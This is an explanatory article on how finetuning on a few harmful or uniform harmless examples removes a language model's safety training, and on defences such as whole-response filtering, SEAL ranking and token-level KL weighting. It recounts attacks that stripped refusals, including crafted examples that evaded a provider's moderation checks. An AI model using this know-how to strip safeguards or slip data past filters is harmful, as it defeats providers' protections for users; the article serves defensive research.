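# Protecting a model's safety during finetuning by weighting each part of a response

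## Finetuning services and how a model learns from each token

Finetuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A retailer might finetune a general chat model on a few hundred of its own support conversations so that the model answers in the retailer's house style and follows its returns policy. Several AI companies sell this as a service. The customer uploads the examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to a private version.

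Most models offered for finetuning have already gone through safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for things like malware or instructions for self-harm. User finetuning can undo much of this training, and a few harmful examples in the customer's file may be enough. The usual defence is an automated filter that keeps or drops each example as a whole. This works poorly for mixed responses, which contain both safe and unsafe text, such as a refusal in the first sentence and working exploit code in the fourth. Token-level safety weighting is meant to address this problem by varying the training signal within a response. Peng and colleagues (2025) named this idea dynamic safety shaping in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* and built a training method on it, STAR-DSS.

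### Who controls what

A finetuning provider starts with a safety-trained model (the reference model), trains it on data the customer uploads, and returns the result. The provider wants the returned model to be as safe as the reference model, but it does not choose the data.

The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how control is divided between customers and providers. Customers decide what goes into the training file. Only providers control the training procedure, and they may also filter or modify the file. A defence must keep the finetuned model harmless while letting it do the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence. The performance requirement rules out trivial solutions, such as barely training the model.

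Customers can submit harmful data by accident or on purpose. A customer may have scraped or logged conversations that it can't inspect, which Huang and colleagues think is the more common case. They also describe a customer who deliberately poisons the model to frame the provider, since the harmful answers come from the provider's servers. Peng and colleagues model the two cases by the share of the file that is harmful, which is under about 5% for a careless customer and up to 100% for a malicious one.

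Huang and colleagues give two reasons against simply repeating the safety training after finetuning. Safety datasets are large, so repeating the training for every customer's job costs too much, and it may damage the skill the customer paid for. In much of the literature, the provider does have some curated data, typically harmful questions paired with safe answers. Peng and colleagues test their method both with and without such a set, because it costs money, needs tuning and can make a model refuse too much.

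These defences depend on the provider running the training. Someone who downloads a model's weights and finetunes the model themselves can skip the defences.

### What the large providers check in 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve finetuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations* timeline as of August 2026. Organisations that had never run finetuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, the same has applied to organisations that have not used a finetuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining active customers can create new finetuning jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing finetuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

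For the jobs that still run, OpenAI tests the finished model. The June 2026 version of its guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists 13 categories of unsafe behaviour, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions and threatening hate. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail. The guide describes no check on the training file, but one evidently exists. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains of an "unsafe training file" error on data they consider clean, and says OpenAI has never explained what triggers it. This is one customer's account, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the filter or the data was at fault.

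Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, publishes more detail. In its April 2026 transparency note, Microsoft states that it evaluates both the training data and the outputs of finetuned models for harmful content, at thresholds that customers cannot change. The 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, an automatic check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm in the data. If any exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, a second check simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent.

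Google still sells supervised tuning. As of June 2026, the sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash, and customers can add an automatic evaluation of the result on measures they define, such as fluency. Amazon's documented safeguard applies later, when people use the model after training. In April 2026, AWS reserved the right to run harm classifiers on the inputs and outputs of models on its Bedrock service, including finetuned models.

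Public documentation surely leaves out some of what OpenAI and Microsoft do, but the checks it describes approve or reject the whole finetuning job. A customer whose file fails a check gets an error message and no model. Research on filtering and weighting aims to produce a safe, working model from the same imperfect file, which would be more useful to an honest customer.

### One response, many small lessons

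Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Microsoft's example, "hamburger" splits into "ham", "bur" and "ger", while the short, common word "pear" is a single token. To write, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The customer's file consists of prompts, each with the response that the customer would like to see. In supervised finetuning, the model does not write its own answer and receive a grade. The training program shows it the prompt and the first few tokens of the given response, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. It does so at every position. A response of 200 tokens therefore yields 200 predictions and 200 separate penalties, which add up to the total penalty, or loss:

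L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T, where ℓ_t = −log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, T is the length of the response and π is the probability under the model being trained. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that reduce L.

Because L is a sum, the adjustment it calls for is also a sum, with one contribution per token. So nothing stops the provider from putting a weight in front of each term:

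L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w_Tℓ_T

Plain finetuning sets every weight to 1. Whole-response filtering sets all the weights in a response to 1 if the example passes the filter and to 0 if it fails. Token-level weighting lets the weights within a response differ, and the difficulty is choosing them well.

When a token has a weight of zero, the model isn't trained to produce it, but the token stays in the text and the model still reads it when predicting everything that follows. If a response contains a harmful paragraph and then an apology, and only the paragraph has weight zero, the model learns to apologise after writing something harmful rather than to avoid writing it.

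### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

The penalty ℓ_t is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model's whole vocabulary is "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", and it is about to answer a harmful request.

| Next word | Reference model | After some finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Sure | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Well | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the customer's data has "Sure" at this position, the reference model's loss is −ln 0.10, about 2.30. After finetuning, the loss falls to −ln 0.60, about 0.51, because the model has learned to imitate the data. If the data had "Sorry" there instead, the reference model's loss would be only −ln 0.80, about 0.22, and the model would have little to learn from that token.

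The loss on "Sure" pushes that word's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, up with a strength of 0.90 (1 minus its current probability). It also pushes the scores for "Sorry" and "Well" down, with strengths of 0.80 and 0.10. The model therefore learns to say "Sure" and unlearns "Sorry" in the same step. A token that the safety-trained model finds very unlikely also produces a stronger push than one it already expected, which partly explains how a small amount of harmful data could do disproportionate damage.

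KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each word, take the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, and add up the results. For the table above:

0.30 × ln(0.30/0.80) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.10) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.10) ≈ −0.29 + 1.08 + 0 ≈ 0.78

Two identical distributions give zero. A slight shift, to 0.75 for "Sorry" and 0.15 for "Sure", gives about 0.01. The order of the distributions also matters. The same table gives about 0.61 when measured from the reference model to the finetuned one. Peng and colleagues put the finetuned model first, as in the calculation here.

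KL divergence is useful as a safety measure because it does not depend on the next token in the customer's data. It compares only the predictions of the model being finetuned and the original model at one position. When both are used as training penalties, cross-entropy moves the model towards the data, while KL divergence pulls it back towards the original. The provider can compute both at every token, so it can adjust the balance between them from one token to the next.

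### Guardrail models

A finetuning service handles too much text for people to check by hand, so identifying unsafe text has to be automated. A guardrail model is a separate language model trained to read a prompt and a response and output "safe" or "unsafe". Peng and colleagues use two families of guardrail models, Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, in sizes from one to eight billion parameters.

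Under the verdict lies a number. The guardrail computes a raw score for the word "safe" and another for the word "unsafe", and the difference between them converts into a probability:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − u))

where s and u are the two raw scores. With s = 2.0 and u = 0.5, P(safe) is about 0.82. A filter that acts only on the verdict treats this response exactly like one that scores 0.51. The probability also allows a guardrail to grade an unfinished response, which is how STAR-DSS gets its weights.

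A guardrail can label a harmless item unsafe (a false positive), so the customer loses good training data, or label a harmful item safe (a false negative), which lets the harm through. On PureBad, a dataset in which every item is harmful, Peng and colleagues measured a false negative rate of 3% for Granite Guardian-3.1-2B and 18% for the larger Llama Guard-3-8B. They suggest the gap may arise because developers train their guardrails on different policies. If so, part of any false negative rate reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful.

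### The test sets

The same few datasets recur throughout this research, and they do three different jobs.

| Dataset | What it contains | What researchers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | Harmful requests across several categories of misuse | Safety test |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests, originally for research on jailbreaks | Safety test |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics | General capability |
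| ARC-Challenge | Hard multiple-choice questions from school science | General capability |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | Harmless customer data, and a test of the skill learned from it |
| PureBad | Harmful requests with harmful answers | Harmful training data |
| BeaverTails | Questions and answers with labels for harm | Harmful training data |
| HH-RLHF | Conversations from Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless assistants | Harmful training data |

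For the two safety tests, Peng and colleagues give the finetuned model the harmful requests and have GPT-4o judge each answer. The safety score is the percentage of answers it judges safe. MMLU and ARC-Challenge test whether the model kept its general ability after finetuning. GSM8K represents the customer's task, so a low score there can mean that the defence stopped the model from learning what the customer wanted.

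A safety score alone is not enough to judge a defence, because a model that can no longer answer anything also does no harm. In one test by Peng and colleagues, a model protected by an earlier defence called Vaccine scored 91.92% for safety on AdvBench but answered only 0.09% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly. Random guessing among four options would get about 25% right.

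## How a few harmful examples undo a model's safety training

Much of the research on this problem goes back to an experiment from October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) finetuned each of two safety-trained chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They trained for five epochs (passes over the data). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used OpenAI's finetuning service, as any customer could.

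The researchers then tested the models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark they had built for the purpose. None of its 330 harmful requests had appeared in training. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5, the worst rating.

| Model | Before finetuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
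| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The smallest GPT-3.5 run cost less than $0.20. The smallest Llama-2 run adjusted the model's parameters only five times, while the original safety training used thousands or millions of examples. More harmful examples soon stopped making much difference. GPT-3.5 was nearly as harmful after 10 examples as after 100, and Llama-2's harmfulness levelled off by 50.

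Ten examples can hardly have taught the models how to answer 330 unrelated requests. The models must have already had most of the relevant knowledge from the text they learned from before their safety training. Finetuning on the ten examples removed their tendency to withhold it.

None of the 100 harmful examples triggered OpenAI's checks on training data at the time. Qi and colleagues then wrote ten examples that contained no harmful text, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor a GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3% after ten passes over this set, and Llama-2's reached 72.1% after five.

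### Newer models

Evidence from 2025 suggests that improvements in safety training since GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 have not fixed the problem. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports attacks that removed the safeguards of the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for finetuning, and found that as few as 10 harmful examples could remove refusal almost entirely. In several cases the more recent models seemed more vulnerable than their predecessors. GPT-4 came between the two generations, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a team that removed its guardrails with 340 examples.

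Peng and colleagues ran plain finetuning on six open models as the baseline for STAR-DSS. They made ten passes over PureBad, the set of 100 harmful pairs from the 2023 experiment. The table gives safety scores for the three Llama models. The scores count safe answers, so higher is better, unlike with the harmfulness rate.

| Model | HEx-PHI before | HEx-PHI after | AdvBench before | AdvBench after |
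|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 97.27 | 12.73 | 99.81 | 3.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.82 | 3.94 | 73.65 | 1.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 75.45 | 4.85 | 90.19 | 3.27 |

Peng and colleagues describe the damage as severe across all six models, which also include Google's Gemma-3-1B, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B. A good starting score did not protect Llama-2, which gave a safe answer to nearly every AdvBench request before finetuning but ended with the same score as the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

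Other harmful datasets had similar effects. Finetuning on BeaverTails left the model with safety scores of 5.76 on HEx-PHI and 5.00 on AdvBench. Finetuning on HH-RLHF did somewhat less damage, with scores of 21.82 and 32.12.

The damage is also easy to miss if a customer checks only that the model still works, because its benchmark scores barely change. After training on PureBad, Llama-3.2-1B answered 47.18% of MMLU questions correctly, down from 47.54%, and its ARC-Challenge score fell by less than half a point.

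### Why 5% of a file can do as much damage as all of it

A customer who carelessly leaves a few harmful examples in a finetuning file can damage a model's safety almost as much as one who uploads only harmful examples. Peng and colleagues corrupted 5% of a GSM8K training set with examples from PureBad and ran plain finetuning on the mixture. Llama-3.2-1B's safety scores fell to 5.15 on HEx-PHI and 4.23 on AdvBench. Training on PureBad alone lowered them to 4.85 and 3.27.

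Part of the explanation is probably that the number of harmful examples matters more than their percentage. Peng and colleagues report only the percentage for this run, but PureBad contains just 100 examples. If each appeared once, the corrupted file had 2,000 examples, 1,900 of them about mathematics. Over ten passes, the model would then have trained on each harmful example ten times, as it did when the file contained only harmful examples.

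The maths problems also do little to counteract the harmful examples, because they give the model no practice in refusing. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that finetuning Llama-2 on GSM8K alone raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 3.3%. This is a small increase, but there is no reason to expect maths data to repair the harm that other examples cause.

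Adding examples of refusals to the finetuning data can prevent much of the damage. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues added 100 safe responses to harmful requests to the 100 harmful examples, and GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate after finetuning dropped from 91.8% to 23.0%. Peng and colleagues got a stronger result with Llama-3.2-1B. They mixed GSM8K, PureBad and safety examples in a ratio of 9:1:1, so about 9% of the data was harmful. After plain finetuning, the model's two safety scores were 73.94 and 89.50, close to the original model's 75.45 and 90.19.

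A provider can judge the risk of a finetuning file better from the number of harmful examples, and whether other examples in the file counteract them, than from the percentage that are harmful. If a customer uploads 10,000 logged conversations and only 0.5% are harmful, the file still contains 50 harmful examples, five times as many as it took to undo GPT-3.5's safety training.

### Safety training mostly changes the opening

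Qi and colleagues (2024) propose that five or six adjustments can reverse so much training because of what they call shallow safety alignment. They argue that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer to a harmful request and leaves its predictions for the rest of the answer largely unchanged.

The models' opening words are repetitive. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

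These few words account for much of a model's safety. Qi and colleagues took the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which had never had safety training, and forced their answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The harmfulness rate dropped from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. In ordinary text, people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked, and a model learns that pattern even without being trained to refuse harmful requests. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its intended effect by making such openings more likely.

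The same dependence works in the other direction. A model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so a compliant opening makes a compliant continuation more likely. In the three-word example from the previous section, finetuning made "Sorry" less likely and "Sure" more likely. Suppose the model goes on to give a harmful answer 1% of the time after "Sorry", 90% of the time after "Sure" and 30% of the time after "Well". The overall chance of a harmful answer is then:

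Before: 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.128

After: 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.573

These continuation rates are invented, and they are the same in both lines. Finetuning has changed the model's prediction at a single position, yet harmful answers have risen from about 13% to 57%.

Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening tokens of harmful answers and let it write the rest. It continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% when given 40, but almost never gave a harmful answer when given none. They also measured the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later on, which means that safety training had changed the models' predictions most at the start.

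Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. When people write example answers to harmful requests for it to imitate, they refuse from the first word, since it would be strange to write half a set of bomb-making instructions and then decline to continue. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and a reward signal grades them. A model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

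### What happens during finetuning

The 2024 paper also measured the damage token by token. Qi and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, in batches of 64, and tested it after every second weight update.

| Adjustments to the model | Harmful answers on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The loss was highest on the first few tokens of the harmful answers. A safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to a compliant opening after a harmful request, and as the previous section showed, low-probability tokens produce the largest updates. Later in the answer, the preceding text is already harmful, so the model assigns a higher probability to harmful continuations and the updates are smaller. The largest updates therefore affect the opening tokens, where safety training has most of its effect. After a few updates, the model's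 predictions had moved much further from the original model's at the beginning of an answer than at the end.

If this account is right, protecting the opening of a response should preserve the model's safety. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training loss that keeps the first five tokens close to the original model, and the share of harmful answers after training on the 100 examples fell from 88.9% to 4.6%. This is better evidence than the measurements alone, since the high loss on early tokens might have been a side effect of something else.

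### How much of the damage the opening explains

If the shallow account is right and safety training is fragile because it stops after a few tokens, deeper training should make a model harder to break. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which the response often begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model then continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0% before this training.

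It also stayed safer than the original model after finetuning on harmless data. Finetuning on harmful data did less damage in several cases, but it could still make the model unsafe, probably because each harmful example contains a whole harmful answer and not only its opening. Slightly longer training can therefore weaken the deeper safety behaviour too.

Later work fits a moderate version of the account, in which standard training affects tokens past the opening of a response, but much more weakly than it could. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares its own staged training with standard direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It measures how strongly each method suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Averaged over three models, suppression between token positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 under the standard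 method and 9.0 under the staged training.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various depths in a response and examined the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart the further the response had gone. The signal was clear at the inserted marker but much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. Models seem able to recognise that an answer has become harmful well after it has begun, but do not normally act on it, which would mean that their refusal is shallow but their recognition of harm is not.

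The evidence supports giving the opening of a response special attention in token-level safety weighting, but a provider can't protect only the first five tokens and leave the rest to the customer. A response may start safely and turn harmful in its fourth sentence, and training on that sentence can still teach the model something the provider does not want.

### Erosion by harmless data

Safety can also decline when a customer's file contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues (2023) finetuned their two models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images.

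| Model | Harmless dataset | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message). Qi and colleagues kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training, so the prompts can't account for the increases.

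These effects are smaller than those of harmful data, but a provider would be unlikely to accept a model that gives the worst possible answer to almost a third of harmful requests. Safety also declined unevenly, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weakest categories, so a test that covered only some kinds of misuse might miss the decline.

Finetuning on Alpaca generally harmed safety more with a higher learning rate (larger adjustments) or smaller batches. More passes over the data did not necessarily harm it more, perhaps because a model trained too long on one dataset gets worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. Adding safety examples helped less than it had with harmful data. Mixing 250 into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and mixing in 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%.

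How much finetuning weakens safety also depends on the model and the task. In the 2024 experiments, Qi and colleagues finetuned Llama-2 on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate was 15.4% after finetuning on a dataset of database queries, compared with 3.3% for GSM8K. Gemma-1.1-7B started at 1.8% and stayed below 3% on all three tasks.

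Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. The shallow account is a more specific version of this. Nearly every answer in a harmless dataset begins by doing what the user asked, so the model sees thousands of examples of compliant openings and none of refusals.

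Some harmless examples damage a model's safety training far more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found the 100 examples in Alpaca whose internal representations most resembled those of harmful examples. A representation is the list of numbers a model uses to encode a piece of text, and similar texts tend to have similar numbers. Most of the 100 examples were requests for lists.

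*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) repeats this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat and compares it with a second selection, made without reference to harmful examples. For this selection, the paper sorts each dataset into groups of examples with similar representations, chooses a group of list-style requests and takes 100 examples from it at random.

| 100 training examples | Harmful answers after finetuning |
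|---|---|
| Alpaca, most similar to harmful examples | 40.67% |
| Alpaca, from one group of similar requests | 56.33% |
| Dolly, most similar to harmful examples | 52.33% |
| Dolly, from one group of similar requests | 68.67% |
| PureBad | 75.00% |

The model gave no harmful answers before finetuning. But finetuning on a hundred harmless requests of the same type did nearly as much damage as finetuning on a hundred harmful ones. The paper suggests that a model fits too narrowly to such uniform data and loses other behaviour.

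Nobody has settled which property of harmless data makes it weaken a model's safety training. Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, blame outliers, which are examples that are unusual for their dataset. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites earlier work that found lists, bullet points and mathematical formats to be the most damaging. That finding seems to conflict with the mild effect of GSM8K on Llama-2, although one result comes from hand-picked examples and the other from a full training set. A customer who wants a model that writes product descriptions as bullet points could easily upload damaging data, and a filter that looks for harmful text would pass all of it.

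### Similarity between the safety data and the customer's data

The shallow account is about where in a response safety is weak. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* proposes a second explanation, that safety is more fragile when the examples used in safety training resemble the customer's examples. On this view, such safety training covers only a narrow range of text, and finetuning in that same range can easily overwrite it.

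To test this, the researchers had to control the safety training, which they couldn't do with a finished commercial model. They started from the base version of Llama-2-7B and trained it to follow instructions, adding safe answers to harmful requests. For each finetuning task, they built three models, using the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task, the 5,000 least similar, and 5,000 chosen at random. Before finetuning, each model gave harmful answers to about 7% of requests. The list examples in the table below are the 100 similar requests from Alpaca.

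| Finetuning data | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| List examples | 74.33% | 72.67% | 71.67% |
| PureBad | 67.00% | 66.67% | 69.67% |
| Alpaca | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| SAMSum | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% |

In three of the four rows, the model with the least similar safety data was the safest after finetuning, as the theory predicts. But the differences are small, since three percentage points on HEx-PHI is about ten answers. With PureBad the order was reversed, and that model was the least safe. The larger Llama-2-13B showed the expected pattern on PureBad. It also had a gap of 10.33 points on SAMSum (80.33% against 70.00%), the largest difference highlighted in the paper.

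Even that gap is small compared with the damage from finetuning itself. Finetuning on PureBad took the 7B models from about 7% to nearly 70%, whichever safety examples they had learned from. Similarity may help explain why one harmless dataset does more damage than another, but it can't be the main reason that a hundred harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. The shallow account better explains that, and the two explanations are compatible.

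The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity in some of these tests. After finetuning on SAMSum, the 7B model gave harmful answers to 48.67% of requests if its safety training had used 1,000 random examples, 36.67% with 5,000, and 29.67% with the full set of about 7,700.

The paper suggests that a provider with several safety-trained models could compare each one's safety data with the customer's file and finetune the model whose data is least similar. It also advises providers to keep their safety data private so that an attacker can't imitate it. Choosing a model this way takes little work once the provider has made the comparison, and the provider can combine it with other defences. But it would leave most of the damage in place, because the gaps between models are a few points on most tasks.

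## Filtering whole responses: what it achieves and where it fails

The most obvious way to prevent this damage is to delete every example that a guardrail model labels unsafe and finetune on the rest. This requires no curated safety data and no change to the training program.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tests this approach on PureBad, the set of 100 harmful examples. Peng and colleagues filtered the set with Granite Guardian-3.1-2B, finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on what remained, and compared the result with three more complex defences.

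| Defence | HEx-PHI | AdvBench | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no finetuning | 75.45 | 90.19 | 47.54 | 59.14 |
| Plain finetuning | 4.85 | 3.27 | 47.18 | 58.71 |
| Safe LoRA | 5.45 | 3.88 | 47.17 | 58.71 |
| Vaccine | 10.61 | 10.96 | 9.39 | 0.09 |
| Deep Token | 35.76 | 51.54 | 46.52 | 55.97 |
| Whole-response filtering | 56.36 | 79.23 | 47.26 | 58.88 |

Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during the safety training that comes before finetuning, so that the model learns to withstand later changes. Safe LoRA corrects the weights after finetuning, using the difference between the safety-trained model and its base version. Deep Token, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a loss that keeps the model's output on the first five tokens close to the original model's. Filtering left the model much safer than any of these methods did, with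 almost no loss of general ability.

The other defences may have done badly partly because Peng and colleagues ran them with their published settings, which their designers had chosen for other models. Deep Token kept safety scores of 86.67 and 95.38 after training on PureBad with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model its designers did use.

A model also keeps its abilities easily if it hardly trains. Granite Guardian misses 3% of PureBad, so the filtered file contained about three examples. A malicious customer would get back roughly the original model, which is a good outcome for the provider. Even so, training on those few examples lowered the model's scores by 19 points on HEx-PHI and 11 on AdvBench.

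The GSM8K file with 5% harmful examples is closer to what a careless customer would upload. Filtering was again the best of the four defences. The filtered model scored 41.82 on HEx-PHI and 55.19 on AdvBench, while none of the other three defences scored above 9 on either test. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 34.65%, slightly better than the 32.98% from plain finetuning. But the model was less safe than after the all-harmful file. If this file held 1,900 maths problems and 100 harmful examples, as the previous section estimated, only about three harmful examples would have passed the filter, as before. The extra loss of safety may come from the much longer training, in which every maths problem also rewards a compliant opening.

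### Ranking examples with SEAL

A guardrail model applies its developer's policy on what counts as harmful. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, instead use a set of safe examples to find out which of the customer's examples conflict with it. They give each customer example i a weight w_i and look for the weights that solve two nested problems:

choose w to minimise L_safe(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimises w₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + w_Nℓ_N(θ)

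Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ_i is the loss on customer example i, N is the number of examples, and L_safe is the average loss on the safe set. The best weights make a model trained on the weighted customer data also fit the safe data well.

Solving this directly would mean finetuning a new model for every candidate set of weights, so Shen and colleagues train two copies of the model side by side. Copy A trains on the safe data and the weighted customer data, while copy B trains on the weighted customer data alone. If a customer example has a loss of 2.4 under A and 0.9 under B, learning the safe data has made that example harder to fit, so its weight goes down. If the loss is 0.7 under A and 0.8 under B, its weight goes up slightly.

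The provider then ranks the examples by weight and finetunes the original model on a fixed share from the top. SEAL uses the weights only for ranking, so it still keeps or drops each response as a whole.

Shen and colleagues left copy B out of their experiments to save memory, assuming its losses would be close to zero. Without copy B, an example ranks lower whenever copy A fits it badly, which could also happen to a difficult but harmless example.

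SEAL was tested on a file that combined 90,000 ordinary instructions from the SlimOrca dataset with 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations. SEAL kept the top-ranked 80%, and GPT-4 compared the answers of a model finetuned on that portion with those of a model finetuned on the whole file. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the SEAL model won 69.29% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI and 53.88% on held-out SlimOrca tasks. A model finetuned on a random 80% won 56.31% and 50.80%.

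SEAL has done less well in several later tests. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of file and got almost the same HEx-PHI win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 68.83%. But SEAL's win rate was only 50.33% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 53.04% when the customer's task was mathematics. Peng and colleagues ran SEAL on Llama-3.2-1B with a file that was 90% GSM8K and 10% PureBad. The finetuned model's safety scores were 13.03 and 15.77.

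These results are compatible because a win rate is relative. A model can beat a badly damaged one in most comparisons and still be unsafe. The low scores also mean SEAL's ranking failed on this file. Only 10% of it was harmful and SEAL dropped 20%, so a perfect ranking would have removed every harmful example.

One possible reason is the choice of safe data. In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues used a withheld part of SlimOrca, and the harmless part of their test file also came from SlimOrca. The ranking may have partly learned to recognise SlimOrca, which would not help it with a file of maths problems.

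Another weakness is SEAL's practice of keeping a fixed share of the file. Keeping 80% was close to ideal for the original test file, because about 80% of it was ordinary instructions, but a provider wouldn't know the right share for a new file. When Peng and colleagues gave SEAL an entirely harmful file, it kept 80% by design, and the safety scores were 7.88 and 8.27.

Keeping fewer training examples is safer, though not necessarily because of how they are ranked. On the model Merlinite-7B, Shen and colleagues found that keeping SEAL's top-ranked 20% improved safety by about 14 points over plain finetuning, while keeping a random 20% improved it by 15.2. SEAL did better than random selection when 80% of the examples were kept, improving safety by 16 to 19 points compared with 5.

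Training the ranker took 14 to 20 hours on one GPU, compared with 16 hours for finetuning on the whole file. Shen and colleagues point out that the ranker has to be trained only once for each dataset. But a finetuning service would have to train a new one for nearly every job, since nearly every job uses a new dataset.

### One soft weight per example

Filtering and SEAL both end in a yes-or-no decision. A provider can instead train on every example but adjust how strongly the model imitates it. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, estimate a risk s between 0 and 1 for each example or batch and use it to set the balance between two penalties:

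L = (1 − β) × cross-entropy + β × KL divergence from the reference model, where β = 0.1 + 0.8s

The weight on imitating the customer's data falls from 90% at zero risk to 10% at maximum risk, and the rest goes to staying close to the reference model. An example with a risk of 0.5 gets an even split.

They estimate risk in two ways. The first uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. In their tests, such probes scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one more than 90% of the time (an AUROC above 0.9). The second uses a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, to rate answers from the reference model and the model in training on a scale from 1 to 5. The probe added almost no training time, while the judge added 17.5%. Each roughly doubled peak memory use.

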